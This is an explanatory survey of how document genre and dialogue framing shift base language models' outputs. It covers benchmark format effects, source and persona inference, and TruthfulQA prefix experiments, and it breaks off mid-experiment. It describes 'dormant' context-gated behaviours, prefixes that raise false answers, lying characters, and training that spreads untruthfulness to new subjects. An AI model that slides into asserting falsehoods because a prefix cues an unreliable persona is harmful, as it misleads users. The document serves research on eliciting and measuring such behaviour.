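# How document genre and dialogue framing change the behaviour of base language models

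## What is a base model, and what counts as a change of context?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A base model is a language model trained only to do this. Developers make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by training a base model further until it answers like an assistant. A base model given the first half of a recipe will most likely produce the rest, and one given an angry forum post may well produce an angry reply.

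How accurate, polite or competent a base model's output looks depends a good deal on the type of document it continues. This complicates testing, because most tests are written as quizzes, and a quiz score may be a poor guide to what the same model produces in a forum thread or a story.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For a text of $n$ tokens the model supplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product:

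$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In training, developers run real documents through the model and adjust its parameters to reduce a penalty on each token, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is 1%. It does not measure whether the text is true or polite. If documents that open in a certain way usually go on to make a false claim, the model gets a lower average penalty by giving that claim a high probability.

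To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling. The starting text is the prefix, and the text the model adds is the continuation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, and at one, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Above zero, the same prefix can give different continuations on different runs, so a single striking output from a base model is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

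In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting some text well requires both grammar and some model of what each character believes and wants. Their example is a passage completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models. In it, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference.

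Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two steps for the Swiss model family of that name. The first trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. The second scores the model's responses against human preferences and a written charter, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Before post-training, many developers now add mid-training, a final and much shorter stretch of base-model training on selected text, and still call the result a base model.

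### One question in five documents

For example, the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis could appear in almost any kind of document. The folk answer is yes, while the medical answer is that there is no good evidence that it does.

| Document | What the prefix contains | What might plausibly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | A thread title, a username, the question, then a second username | An anecdote about somebody's uncle, or a joke |
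| Short story | A boy asks his grandmother the question, and the text stops at her opening quotation mark | Whatever suits the grandmother, quite possibly the folk answer |
| Encyclopedia entry | The title "Knuckle cracking", a heading "Effects on the joints", the first words of a sentence | A flat statement with a reference, real or invented |
| Two-person chat | The name Maya and the question, then the name Tom and a colon | A short, casual reply |
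| Assistant transcript | The same layout, with a user in Maya's place and an AI assistant in Tom's | A polite explanatory paragraph |

The last column lists guesses about what is typical of each kind of text, to show what a measurement would have to check.

Several easily confused things change between these rows. Genre is the kind of document, such as a thread, story or encyclopedia entry. A dialogue frame is a layout that presents text as turns between named speakers, and an assistant transcript is a dialogue frame in which one speaker is an AI assistant. Topic is what the text is about, and it stays the same here. Wording is the exact choice of words.

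The two chats make the cleanest comparison in the table because only the speakers' names differ, so any difference in the answers can be attributed to the names. The forum thread and the encyclopedia entry differ in more than genre. Their wording differs because an encyclopedia does not ask its readers questions, and the thread has named speakers, which makes it partly a dialogue. A researcher who found more folk answers in the thread could not tell which of these differences was responsible. Researchers usually change one thing at a time where the genre allows it. Otherwise, they write many prefixes per genre and compare the difference between genres with the variation within each.

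The assistant transcript predates most post-trained chatbots. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 a group of researchers got a language model to act as a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. The model was still predicting text, and the sample conversations made helpful replies the most likely continuation.

### Rates, and what "dormant" can mean

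Because sampling is random, it makes sense to describe a base model's behaviour by how often it occurs. For a behaviour such as asserting that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the rate in a given kind of context is the share of continuations that show it when many are sampled from many prefixes of that kind. A behaviour is context-gated when this rate depends strongly on the kind of context. How strong the dependence must be is a matter of judgement, and the rate also varies with the sampling temperature and with the person or program that decides which continuations show the behaviour.

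Some context-gated behaviours look absent under one prompt and are obvious under another. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in 10,000 continuations of a quiz question and one in 20 continuations of a forum post. A tester who samples 200 continuations of the quiz question has about a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 200 continuations of the forum post, the tester will almost certainly see it, probably around ten times. A count of zero in 200 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 1.5%, so it does not show that the rate is zero.

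A behaviour can reasonably be called "dormant" if it is too rare to detect under one prompt but measurable under another. This definition doesn't require any mechanism for hiding the behaviour, although the word unfortunately suggests something lying in wait. Insults are rare in the continuation of an encyclopedia entry because encyclopedias seldom contain them, and recipes are rare there for the same reason.

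### The quiz as the standard prompt

Multiple-choice questions are the most common benchmark for base models, according to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests. The tester normally begins the prefix with a few solved examples, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions and the examples show it what sort of text it is continuing. *OLMES* specifies five. The real question follows, and the tester can score the model's answer in either of two ways.

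Testers can give a base model a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the first, they list the options with letters, end the prefix at "Answer:", and see which letter the model makes most probable. In the second, which researchers call the cloze format, they leave out the list, put each option after the question in turn, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the words themselves. For a question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, they compare "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations. Longer answers have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so testers correct for length. Some divide the log-probability by the number of characters or tokens. Others compare the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which also removes the advantage of common phrases.

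The choice of format can change a model's score substantially. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for the base model Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. It scored 60.2% with the cloze format and 78.6% with the letter format, both with 25 solved examples.

Letters are not always the better choice. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran both formats on 22 models, base and post-trained, over eight benchmarks. Letters won clearly on science and general-knowledge questions. The cloze format won on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible ending to a short description of an everyday scene. One base model, Mistral-Small-24B-Base, shows both effects at full size:

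| Accuracy of Mistral-Small-24B-Base | Letters, no examples | Letters, 1 example | Letters, 10 examples | Cloze, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.2% | 74.6% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 48.5% |

HellaSwag has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A tester who saw only the first column would wrongly conclude that this model cannot tell a sensible ending from a silly one. A single solved example recovers most of the score. Smaller models recover less. Llama 3.1 8B reaches 53.8% with ten examples, compared with 78.5% in the cloze format. Lee and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the cloze format suits HellaSwag because continuing a scene is what the model was trained to do. The reverse result on ARC-Challenge probably occurs because a question that asks "which of the following" is hard to answer without seeing the options.

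All of this variation, though large, is within one genre, because every prefix is a quiz, usually starting with a run of correct answers. When the tester only compares probabilities, the model never produces a continuation, so the test cannot detect an insult, an invented reference or a change of character. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also describes tests in which base models write out mathematical solutions and computer code, but these are exam papers too. Quiz prompts cover only a small part of the range of text on which Olmo 3 was first trained. That text was about 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% code, and web pages alone include forums, fiction, news and shop listings.

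### Which base models can outsiders study?

To study a base model, an outsider needs at least its weights, the numbers set by training. Many companies publish weights, but sometimes only for the post-trained version. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Alibaba's strong Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Without the training data, an outsider also can't tell whether a base model that gives folk answers in forum threads learned them from forum threads.

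Researchers can check what a fully open model was trained on. Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, comes with its training data and with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, comes with checkpoints and scripts that rebuild its training data. Marin and K2-V2 are also fully open. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, so results from them may not carry over to the base models behind leading chatbots.

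These models are still trained only to predict the next token, but the text they learn from has changed. The mid-training text for Olmo 3 runs to 100 billion tokens, of which about 14% is synthetic question-and-answer text, 6% is instruction data and 8% is worked chains of reasoning. For one part of the mix, the developers changed the genre of the source text by having a chat model rewrite Reddit posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. In a short trial run, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that is also multiple-choice, from 55.6% to 58.8%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same institute's previous model, which already had a specialised mix late in training.

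 *2 OLMo 2 Furious* credits that mix with significant gains on many benchmarks.

Apertus was trained on less instruction and task data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added it only in the last stage of pretraining, where it made up roughly 3 billion of almost 3 trillion tokens. Two models called "base" can therefore differ a good deal in how much question-answering they were trained on, even without counting the assistant transcripts that may have been in their ordinary web data.

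The layout of a dialogue also matters. Chat models use a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Some of these markers are special tokens that never occur in ordinary text. When Ettinger and colleagues left such tokens in the instruction data during a trial run, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4% to zero. The score was 46.0% when the same template was spelled out in ordinary characters. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to put the special tokens into its answers, and mostly this broke the software that reads them. The developers dropped the template and separated the messages with blank lines, so a dialogue with names and colons is a fairer test of the Olmo 3 base model than one with chat-template markers.

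Researchers who want a purer next-token predictor can use a checkpoint from before mid-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Olmo 3 and Apertus, but its results suggest that a base model's response to a misleading context can flip between neighbouring checkpoints. One test gives the model solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer is 8. A model that copies the pattern will answer 4. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These prompts are designed to mislead, and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady over the same period. Even so, anyone who finds a context-gated behaviour in one checkpoint would do well to look for it in the next.

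## How can a few lines of text select one way of behaving?

A base model is trained on documents from encyclopedias, forums, novels, shops and many other sources. Most of these documents carry no label, but their opening lines usually show where they came from. A model that uses these clues gets a lower training loss than one that predicts the same average text everywhere. According to the main explanation of context effects, a prefix changes a model's behaviour because it is evidence about the source of the text, and the model predicts what that source would write next.

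### Averaging over possible sources

Let $s$ stand for a possible source. The probability of the next piece of text is then a weighted average over sources:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{s}P(s\mid\text{context})\;P(\text{next}\mid s,\text{context})$$

The first factor is the probability that the text so far comes from source $s$, and the second is the probability of the next words if it does. A source can be as broad as "forums" or as narrow as one author in a bad mood. Saying that a model "infers" a source means only that its probabilities shift in this way, which needn't involve anything like deliberation.

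The question about knuckle cracking can serve as an example again, this time with three possible sources and invented numbers. Before any clue about the genre, the text has a 20% chance of coming from a reference work, 60% from a forum and 20% from fiction. The false folk answer appears 5% of the time in reference works, 40% in forums and 60% in fiction. Now suppose the question sits under a header like "Effects on the joints", which appears in half of the relevant reference texts but only 5% of forum texts and 1% of fiction. By Bayes' rule, each source's new weight is its old weight times the header's probability under that source, divided by the sum of these products (here 0.132) so that the new weights add up to one.

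| Source (invented numbers) | Weight before | Rate of false answers | Probability of the header | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | 20% | 5% | 0.5 | 75.8% |
| Forum | 60% | 40% | 0.05 | 22.7% |
| Fiction | 20% | 60% | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| Overall rate of false answers | 37% | | | 14% |

The header changes only the weight given to each source. It adds no information about arthritis, and each source is exactly as unreliable as before. The overall rate therefore has to stay between 5% and 60%, the rates of the most and least reliable sources, however the header is written.

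A few lines are often enough because the evidence from each token multiplies. If every token in a passage is 10% more probable under one source than under another, 50 tokens favour the first source by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117 to 1. Spelling, layout, a username and a date all contribute evidence.

Sampling adds to the effect because whatever the model generates becomes part of the context. Suppose there is no header and the first answer is false. The weight on the reference work drops from 20% to under 3%, and the chance of a false answer to a second, similar question rises from 37% to 46%. After a true first answer, that chance would have fallen to 32%. So a base model's errors should cluster within a document, even if each source makes its errors independently.

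The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any way of dividing documents into sources, so it can't show that anything inside a neural network corresponds to $s$. A model could produce the same probabilities without keeping track of a source, so whether real models keep track of one is an empirical question.

### Authors, characters and personas

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on an imaginary encyclopedia to test whether it would learn to track the encyclopedia's authors without being told about them. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by one author. The network saw 10,000 articles, none labelled with its author.

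The trained network generated articles that contradicted each other, but most made sense on their own: 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the authors who believe everything. Andreas then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article, and it identified the type of author 98% of the time.

That is probably close to the best possible result. If each statement is one token and the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will, by chance, take the first five statements from a single set in one article out of 16. Nobody could tell those five statements from a partisan's, so even perfect guessing would be right 97.9% of the time.

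The classifier shows that the network's internal state contains the information, but the network might not use it. To test this, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by the first type of author and had it generate text. It then produced that type of author's statements 89% of the time. This result matters more for the explanation than the classifier does, because it shows that the internal state drives the output.

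Real authors are harder to model because they can hold unusual beliefs. Andreas asks what a model should predict after the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few training documents can have contained this claim, so the model needs some way to infer what else a person who believed it would believe. He claims only that language models "sometimes" form "approximate, partial" representations of what an author believes and wants, and that these affect the text the models predict.

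He also recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review's rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its maximum or minimum made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. A reviewer's attitude is only a simple example of a "source", but here it can be measured inside a network trained on real text.

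Stories and chats have characters as well as an author. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which is explicitly about base models, describes a model in a dialogue as playing a role. The opening lines describe a character, and the most plausible continuation is whatever that character would say. As the conversation goes on, it adds to this description or overrides it, and the role changes. A user can therefore steer a dialogue far from its starting character without intending to.

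Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in the comparison with an actor. An actor knows the part before the play begins, whereas the model has only a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the text grows. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play that part and, at the end, name an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because no object was chosen at the start. (A program could avoid this by having the model write an object down in hidden text first.) Shanahan and colleagues don't count how often this happens, but anyone can try it with a chatbot that has a "regenerate" button.

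In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators and distinguished them from the characters they produce, called simulacra. The simulator is the model together with the sampling procedure. A simulacrum can seem to have goals and opinions that the simulator lacks, so there is no authentic voice underneath the characters. When a base model produces a threat, the threat shows that the training text contained people who make threats and that the prefix made one of them likely.

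Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether simulacra exist as explicit representations inside the network. They offer a vocabulary for describing behaviour, so they make a weaker claim than Andreas does.

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to chatbots in their persona selection model. They use "persona" for a character that a model has learned to simulate, whether it comes from a real person, a fictional one or an AI system. For a base model, their account matches the one above. They add that it still broadly holds after post-training, which refines one persona, the assistant. If so, training a model to give a certain response should also make it more like the sort of character who would respond that way. They cite a case in which training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century. They do not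 claim that the general idea is new, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

### Training with the source written down

Ordinary training text usually doesn't state its source, so the first factor in the formula, the model's inference about the source, is hard to observe. Several teams have put a label at the start of the text, usually to control the output or make training cheaper. The label leaves little to infer, so these models mainly show the second factor, which is how differently one network can write for different sources.

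In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a code for the collection it came from, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Given the code for horror stories and the words "A knife", the model produced a scene with screaming and a large weeping spider. Given the code for reviews and the same two words, it produced a four-star review of some kitchen knives.

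Web addresses also worked as codes, including addresses the team had made up. One such address was for a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. When the address had a 2007 date, the model wrote about Bush and Blair. With a 2014 date it wrote about Obama and Cameron, and with a 2018 date, Trump and May. Because the developers chose which samples to print, these examples show that the model can respond this way but not how often it does.

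Keskar and colleagues also ran the process in reverse. With $c$ for the code and $x$ for the text, they computed

$$P(c\mid x)\propto P(x\mid c)\,P(c)$$

which is the same Bayes' rule as in the knuckle example. They gave every code an equal starting weight, because weights based on the amount of training text favoured the large collections too heavily. The opening of a Shakespeare sonnet came out as most likely to be from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. A sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent was traced by the model to Reddit's legal advice section. But "Global warming is a lie." pointed first to the sections for unpopular opinions and conspiracies, while the same words without the full stop pointed first to a section for simple explanations, and conspiracies dropped out of the top three. A full stop is a very small clue to carry so much weight.

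A label can rate a text instead of naming a place. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score the toxicity of every sentence in the training data, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score. They trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of this text. When they generated 4,096 texts starting with the "good" marker, the classifier gave them an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for texts from a model trained in the ordinary way. This thirteenfold drop may somewhat overstate the method's effect, since the same classifier assigned the markers and graded the results. Still, one marker was enough to make toxic sentences rare in the output, even though the model had been trained on them.

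In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran the closest of these experiments to ordinary pretraining. They put the source website's address above each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without one. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. They then gave it questions with no solved examples, under the address of either Fact Monster, a trivia site, or 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts.

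| Start of the prefix | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address | 54.7% | 48.4% | 43.2% |
| 4chan | 53.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Fact Monster | 60.9% | 52.4% | 45.7% |

All three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or science. With 1,000 questions per test, a difference of a point or two could be noise, so the 4chan address may have had little effect. The six-point gain from the Fact Monster address on CommonsenseQA is less likely to be noise. That address contains none of the answers, so it made some of what the model had already learned affect its answers more.

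Addresses had less effect on a model that Gao and colleagues trained without them. They invented a suitable address for each of ten tests, which raised this model's average score from 55.7% to 55.8% and that of the model trained on addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%. A likely reason, given the formula, is that training documents rarely start with their own address, so an address is about equally improbable under every source and hardly changes the weights. Starting with Wikipedia's address still lowered the toxicity of the ordinary model's output, though by less than for the model trained on addresses.

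Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's address with a random string, using the same string for every document from that site. Without any label at test time, the model's average score was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. So the benefit in training came from learning which documents belong together, and didn't require the meaning of words such as "wikipedia". This fits the formula, where a source is any group of documents that resemble each other.

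A model can also come to depend on its label. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in until the end of training, the model's average score on prefixes without an address was 50.3%, more than five points below the ordinary model's. They ran each experiment only once and say they don't know the mechanism behind the gains.

These experiments show that one network can write in several quite distinct ways and switch between them in response to a small cue. They provide weaker evidence about whether an ordinary base model infers the source of unlabelled text.

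### Does the model represent a source, or copy the surface?

The rival explanation, which doesn't involve sources, is that the model copies surface patterns because text tends to continue as it began. Insults in the prefix make more insults likely, and the same is true of bad spelling and runs of wrong answers. Marks and colleagues mention a similar view, that AI assistants narrowly match the user's input to patterns in the training data.

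Base models do sometimes copy surface patterns. After sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, the Olmo 3 checkpoint answered the next one with 4. It was extending a list of numbers, and we don't need to suppose that it was imitating an author who can't add. The full stop in the global warming example also looks like a surface effect, although punctuation could be evidence of the source if people write complete sentences in some forums and headlines in others.

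The two explanations make the same predictions for most prefixes, because different sources produce visibly different text. Both predict that a rude thread will lead to rude replies. Their predictions differ for traits that the prefix has not displayed. If the model has inferred a source, everything typical of that source should become more likely, including habits that have not yet appeared. Surface copying should affect only traits already in the text.

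For example, a researcher could write two forum threads that give the same correct advice about growing tomatoes, one carefully edited and the other full of misspellings and exclamation marks. Each thread ends with somebody asking whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model writes the next reply. Before that question, neither thread mentions health or contains a false statement. If the untidy thread leads to more exclamation marks but the same share of replies giving the folk answer, that it does, surface copying is enough to explain the result. A larger share of folk answers would suggest that the model has inferred a type of author. The researcher would need many pairs of threads, including some in which the errors look more like a second-language writer's than a careless one's, because the two explanations should predict different results for these too.

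If models only copy the surface features of a prefix, testers can focus on prefixes that already contain false or hostile text. But if models infer what kind of source produced the prefix, one with nothing objectionable in it could still raise the rate of such text, and a search for bad words would not flag it.

The evidence so far leans towards the view that models infer a source for the text, but little of it rules out other explanations. Andreas points to a test whose questions have a wrong answer as their most common answer on the internet. In a standard question-and-answer format, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prefix attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prefix contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The questions in these prefixes were unrelated to those in the test, so the model could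 not have copied the answers. However, the professor's prefix explicitly described somebody who wants to be truthful, and the conspiracy prefix contained falsehoods. A model that had learned to follow false statements with more false statements, on any subject, would show at least the drop without inferring a source.

The bird names fit the test better. An obsolete bird name has no direct connection to the number of American states, and the obvious link between them is a 19th-century writer. But that result comes from further training, which changes the model's parameters, while a prefix does not. The result makes it more plausible that a model infers the source of a text from a prefix, but doesn't demonstrate it.

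Even after a clean positive result, a defender of the surface account could say that the model has learned a direct association between exclamation marks and folk medicine, along with thousands of similar ones, and that no single thing inside it represents a careless author. With enough of these associations, the model's output would be hard to distinguish from that of a model that infers a source. Andreas himself allows that a purely syntactic account might still explain the results of experiments on how models keep track of objects in a story.

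To settle this, researchers have to find a candidate for the source inside the network, change it while leaving the prefix alone, and see whether many unrelated traits change together, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia. Marks and colleagues report similar work on large chat models. Researchers found internal features that are active when people in the training text are sarcastic, secretive or flattering, and adding one of these features to the model's activations made the assistant behave in the same way. But each feature controls a single trait, whereas an inferred author would be a bundle of traits that change together. The strongest demonstration of such a bundle is still Andreas's experiment, which used an encyclopedia with three kinds of author.

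## Are base models less truthful in some kinds of document?

At least one base model was less truthful in a quiz than in a chat. In 2021, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, gave false answers to about 80% of a set of tricky questions laid out as a quiz, and to about 52% when they were laid out as a chat between two people. Most of the difference came from more evasive answers in the chat, where GPT-3 gave only slightly more correct information.

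### Imitation, ignorance and lying characters

A base model can make a false statement because the statement suits the document or because the model never learned the correct answer. Suppose it has learned both the folk answer and the medical answer to whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It may still give the folk answer in a forum thread because people in forums often do. If it never learned the medical answer, it will probably get the question wrong in an encyclopedia entry too, and changing the genre won't help much.

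Fiction adds lies. Suppose the grandmother in the short story is a retired doctor who hates the noise, and she tells the boy that his knuckles will swell up. The character is lying, and a model that writes this line has continued the story well. To count lies, a researcher would have to work out what each character believes as well as what is true. None of the studies below does this, so they offer no estimate of how often base models write lying characters. (Sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, is a separate problem that belongs with assistant transcripts.)

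One wrong answer isn't enough to show why a model got a question wrong, so it helps to ask the same question in several contexts. If the model reliably answers correctly in one of them, a lack of knowledge can't explain its wrong answers in the others.

### GPT-3 after six different prefixes

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that the training text makes likely. One of the questions is about cracking your knuckles, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643) is a different sort of error, since no popular belief explains it.

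The researchers ran GPT-3 at temperature zero with each of six prefixes before the questions. They then graded the answers themselves, without knowing which prefix had produced which answer.

| Prefix | What it contains | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | Three questions with a conspiracy theorist's answers, one of which recommends crystals and psychic mediums | 12.5% | 10.9% |
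| Quiz | Five trivia questions answered correctly, and a nonsense question answered "I have no comment" | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| None | Only the question | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | A blogger who has given long answers before introduces today's question | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat | One username thanks another and asks one more question | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | The quiz, with instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain | 58.1% | 21.4% |

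Andreas's figure of about 38% for the quiz format doesn't match these results, which put it at 20.4%.

An answer counts as true here if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100%. The professor's instructions ask for exactly that reply, and 37% of all answers after his prefix were true but uninformative, compared with 2% after the quiz. The 58% of answers that were true after the professor's prefix therefore largely measures how well GPT-3 followed his instructions.

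Apart from the conspiracy theorist, the figures in the last column stay between 18% and 24%, and with 817 questions a gap of two or three points could easily be noise. So these changes of document strongly affected how often GPT-3 made a false claim, but had little effect on how often it gave useful correct information. The change in false claims still matters to someone worried about being misled.

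The comparison was unfair to the quiz prefix because Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently got right after that prefix. They also report results for the other 380 questions, which they did not filter this way, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. The scores were 0.16 for the conspiracy theorist, 0.28 for the quiz, 0.32 with no prefix, 0.38 for the blog, 0.49 for the chat and 0.60 for the professor. The order is the same, so the selection explains only a small part of the differences.

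A bigger weakness is that each kind of document had just one prefix. The chat is friendly and its second speaker has just been helpful, so a chat between two people swapping rumours might have scored quite differently. The results show that the prefix matters a great deal, but not whether base models are generally more truthful in chats than in blogs.

To test whether false answers came from imitation or ignorance, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it kept its form but lost the misconception. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops, it answered that they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions and generally worse on the originals. This is the expected result if models imitate their training text, because a larger model should learn popular errors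 along with everything else. Lin and colleagues accept that some of their questions may exploit weaknesses other than imitation. Larger models also didn't keep getting worse. On a multiple-choice version, some later models, including DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, improved again at the largest sizes.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The questions and their answers have been online since 2021, so a base model trained today may well have them in its training data.

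### Why one falsehood makes the next more likely

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple reason why the conspiracy theorist's prefix should work. If false statements tend to occur near other false statements, a model that detects one error in a document can better predict the rest of it.

They calculate the benefit for an artificial page with two claims, which are either both true or both random. If a share $\rho$ of pages is true, and there are very many possible wrong answers, then keeping track of the kind of page lowers the average penalty on the second claim by

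$$H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The entropy of whether a page is true is 0.69 nats when half of the pages are true, and about 0.06 nats when 99% are. A model can therefore gain most from tracking truth when its training text is split almost evenly between true and false pages.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on pages like these. It quickly memorised the facts and only later began to separate true pages from false ones. The network adds what it has memorised about a subject, with opposite sign, to the claim on the page. If the two agree, they mostly cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalising step then scales every vector to the same length, which amplifies the network's prediction for the next claim. If they disagree, nothing cancels, and the next prediction is less confident. A false claim therefore makes the network rely less on the facts it has memorised,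 without needing any representation of an author. Ravfogel and colleagues report that false prefixes bias later predictions in pretrained language models too.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. It comes from articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labels were "false", and two events from the same article were both "false" 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But labels of this type normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a "false" event, so some of the clustering may reflect accurate denials rather than falsehoods.

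### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that reliable sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They suggest that a model can use these features to group the sources into a truthful persona, and apply it to subjects that a particular source does not cover in the training text. Like Lin and colleagues, they study falsehoods that the training text supports and exclude those that a model makes up.

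They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. They gave Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA and recorded its internal activations at each token of the question. An automatic grader then marked each of Alpaca's answers as truthful or untruthful. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on half of the questions to predict this mark from the activations recorded before the answer began. On the other half, the probe did better than random guessing, with an accuracy of up to about 70%.

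The probe's result is modest, because only about 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful and always predicting "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time. The probe may also be detecting types of question that Alpaca gets wrong, which needn't involve a persona. Joshi and colleagues checked whether topic alone could explain the result, and the probe still beat guessing in five of the six largest categories. They think it probably picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

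Their second experiment is more persuasive. They trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, which concern unrelated facts. In other runs, they trained it on false answers, or on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested each version on a separate set of misconceptions.

| Further training | Truthful on unseen TruthfulQA questions | Truthful on other misconceptions |
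|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 21.3% | 49.2% |

These are human judgements, with margins of error of up to about 7 points in the first column of results and 11 in the second. A model can't learn about the climate from being taught that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the training must have changed something more general. Training on 20% of the questions worked about as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the training selected a way of answering that the model already had.

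However, many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved by learning to contradict the question. On the other misconceptions, the gain from truthful training is within the margin of error, but the loss from false training exceeds it. So there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new subjects than that truthfulness does.

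#### Truthful and untruthful calculators

In their third experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested whether the structure of the training text produces this generalisation. They trained a small network from scratch on equations attributed to several imaginary agents. Each equation starts with its agent's name and uses an invented operation that has a true and a false meaning. One operation, applied to 3 and 2, might give 5 under the true meaning (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%.

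In one version of the training data, some agents are truthful about every operation and others about none. In the other version, each agent is truthful about some operations and untruthful about the rest, so there is no group of generally truthful agents. The network then has to predict how an agent will use an operation that the agent never used in training.

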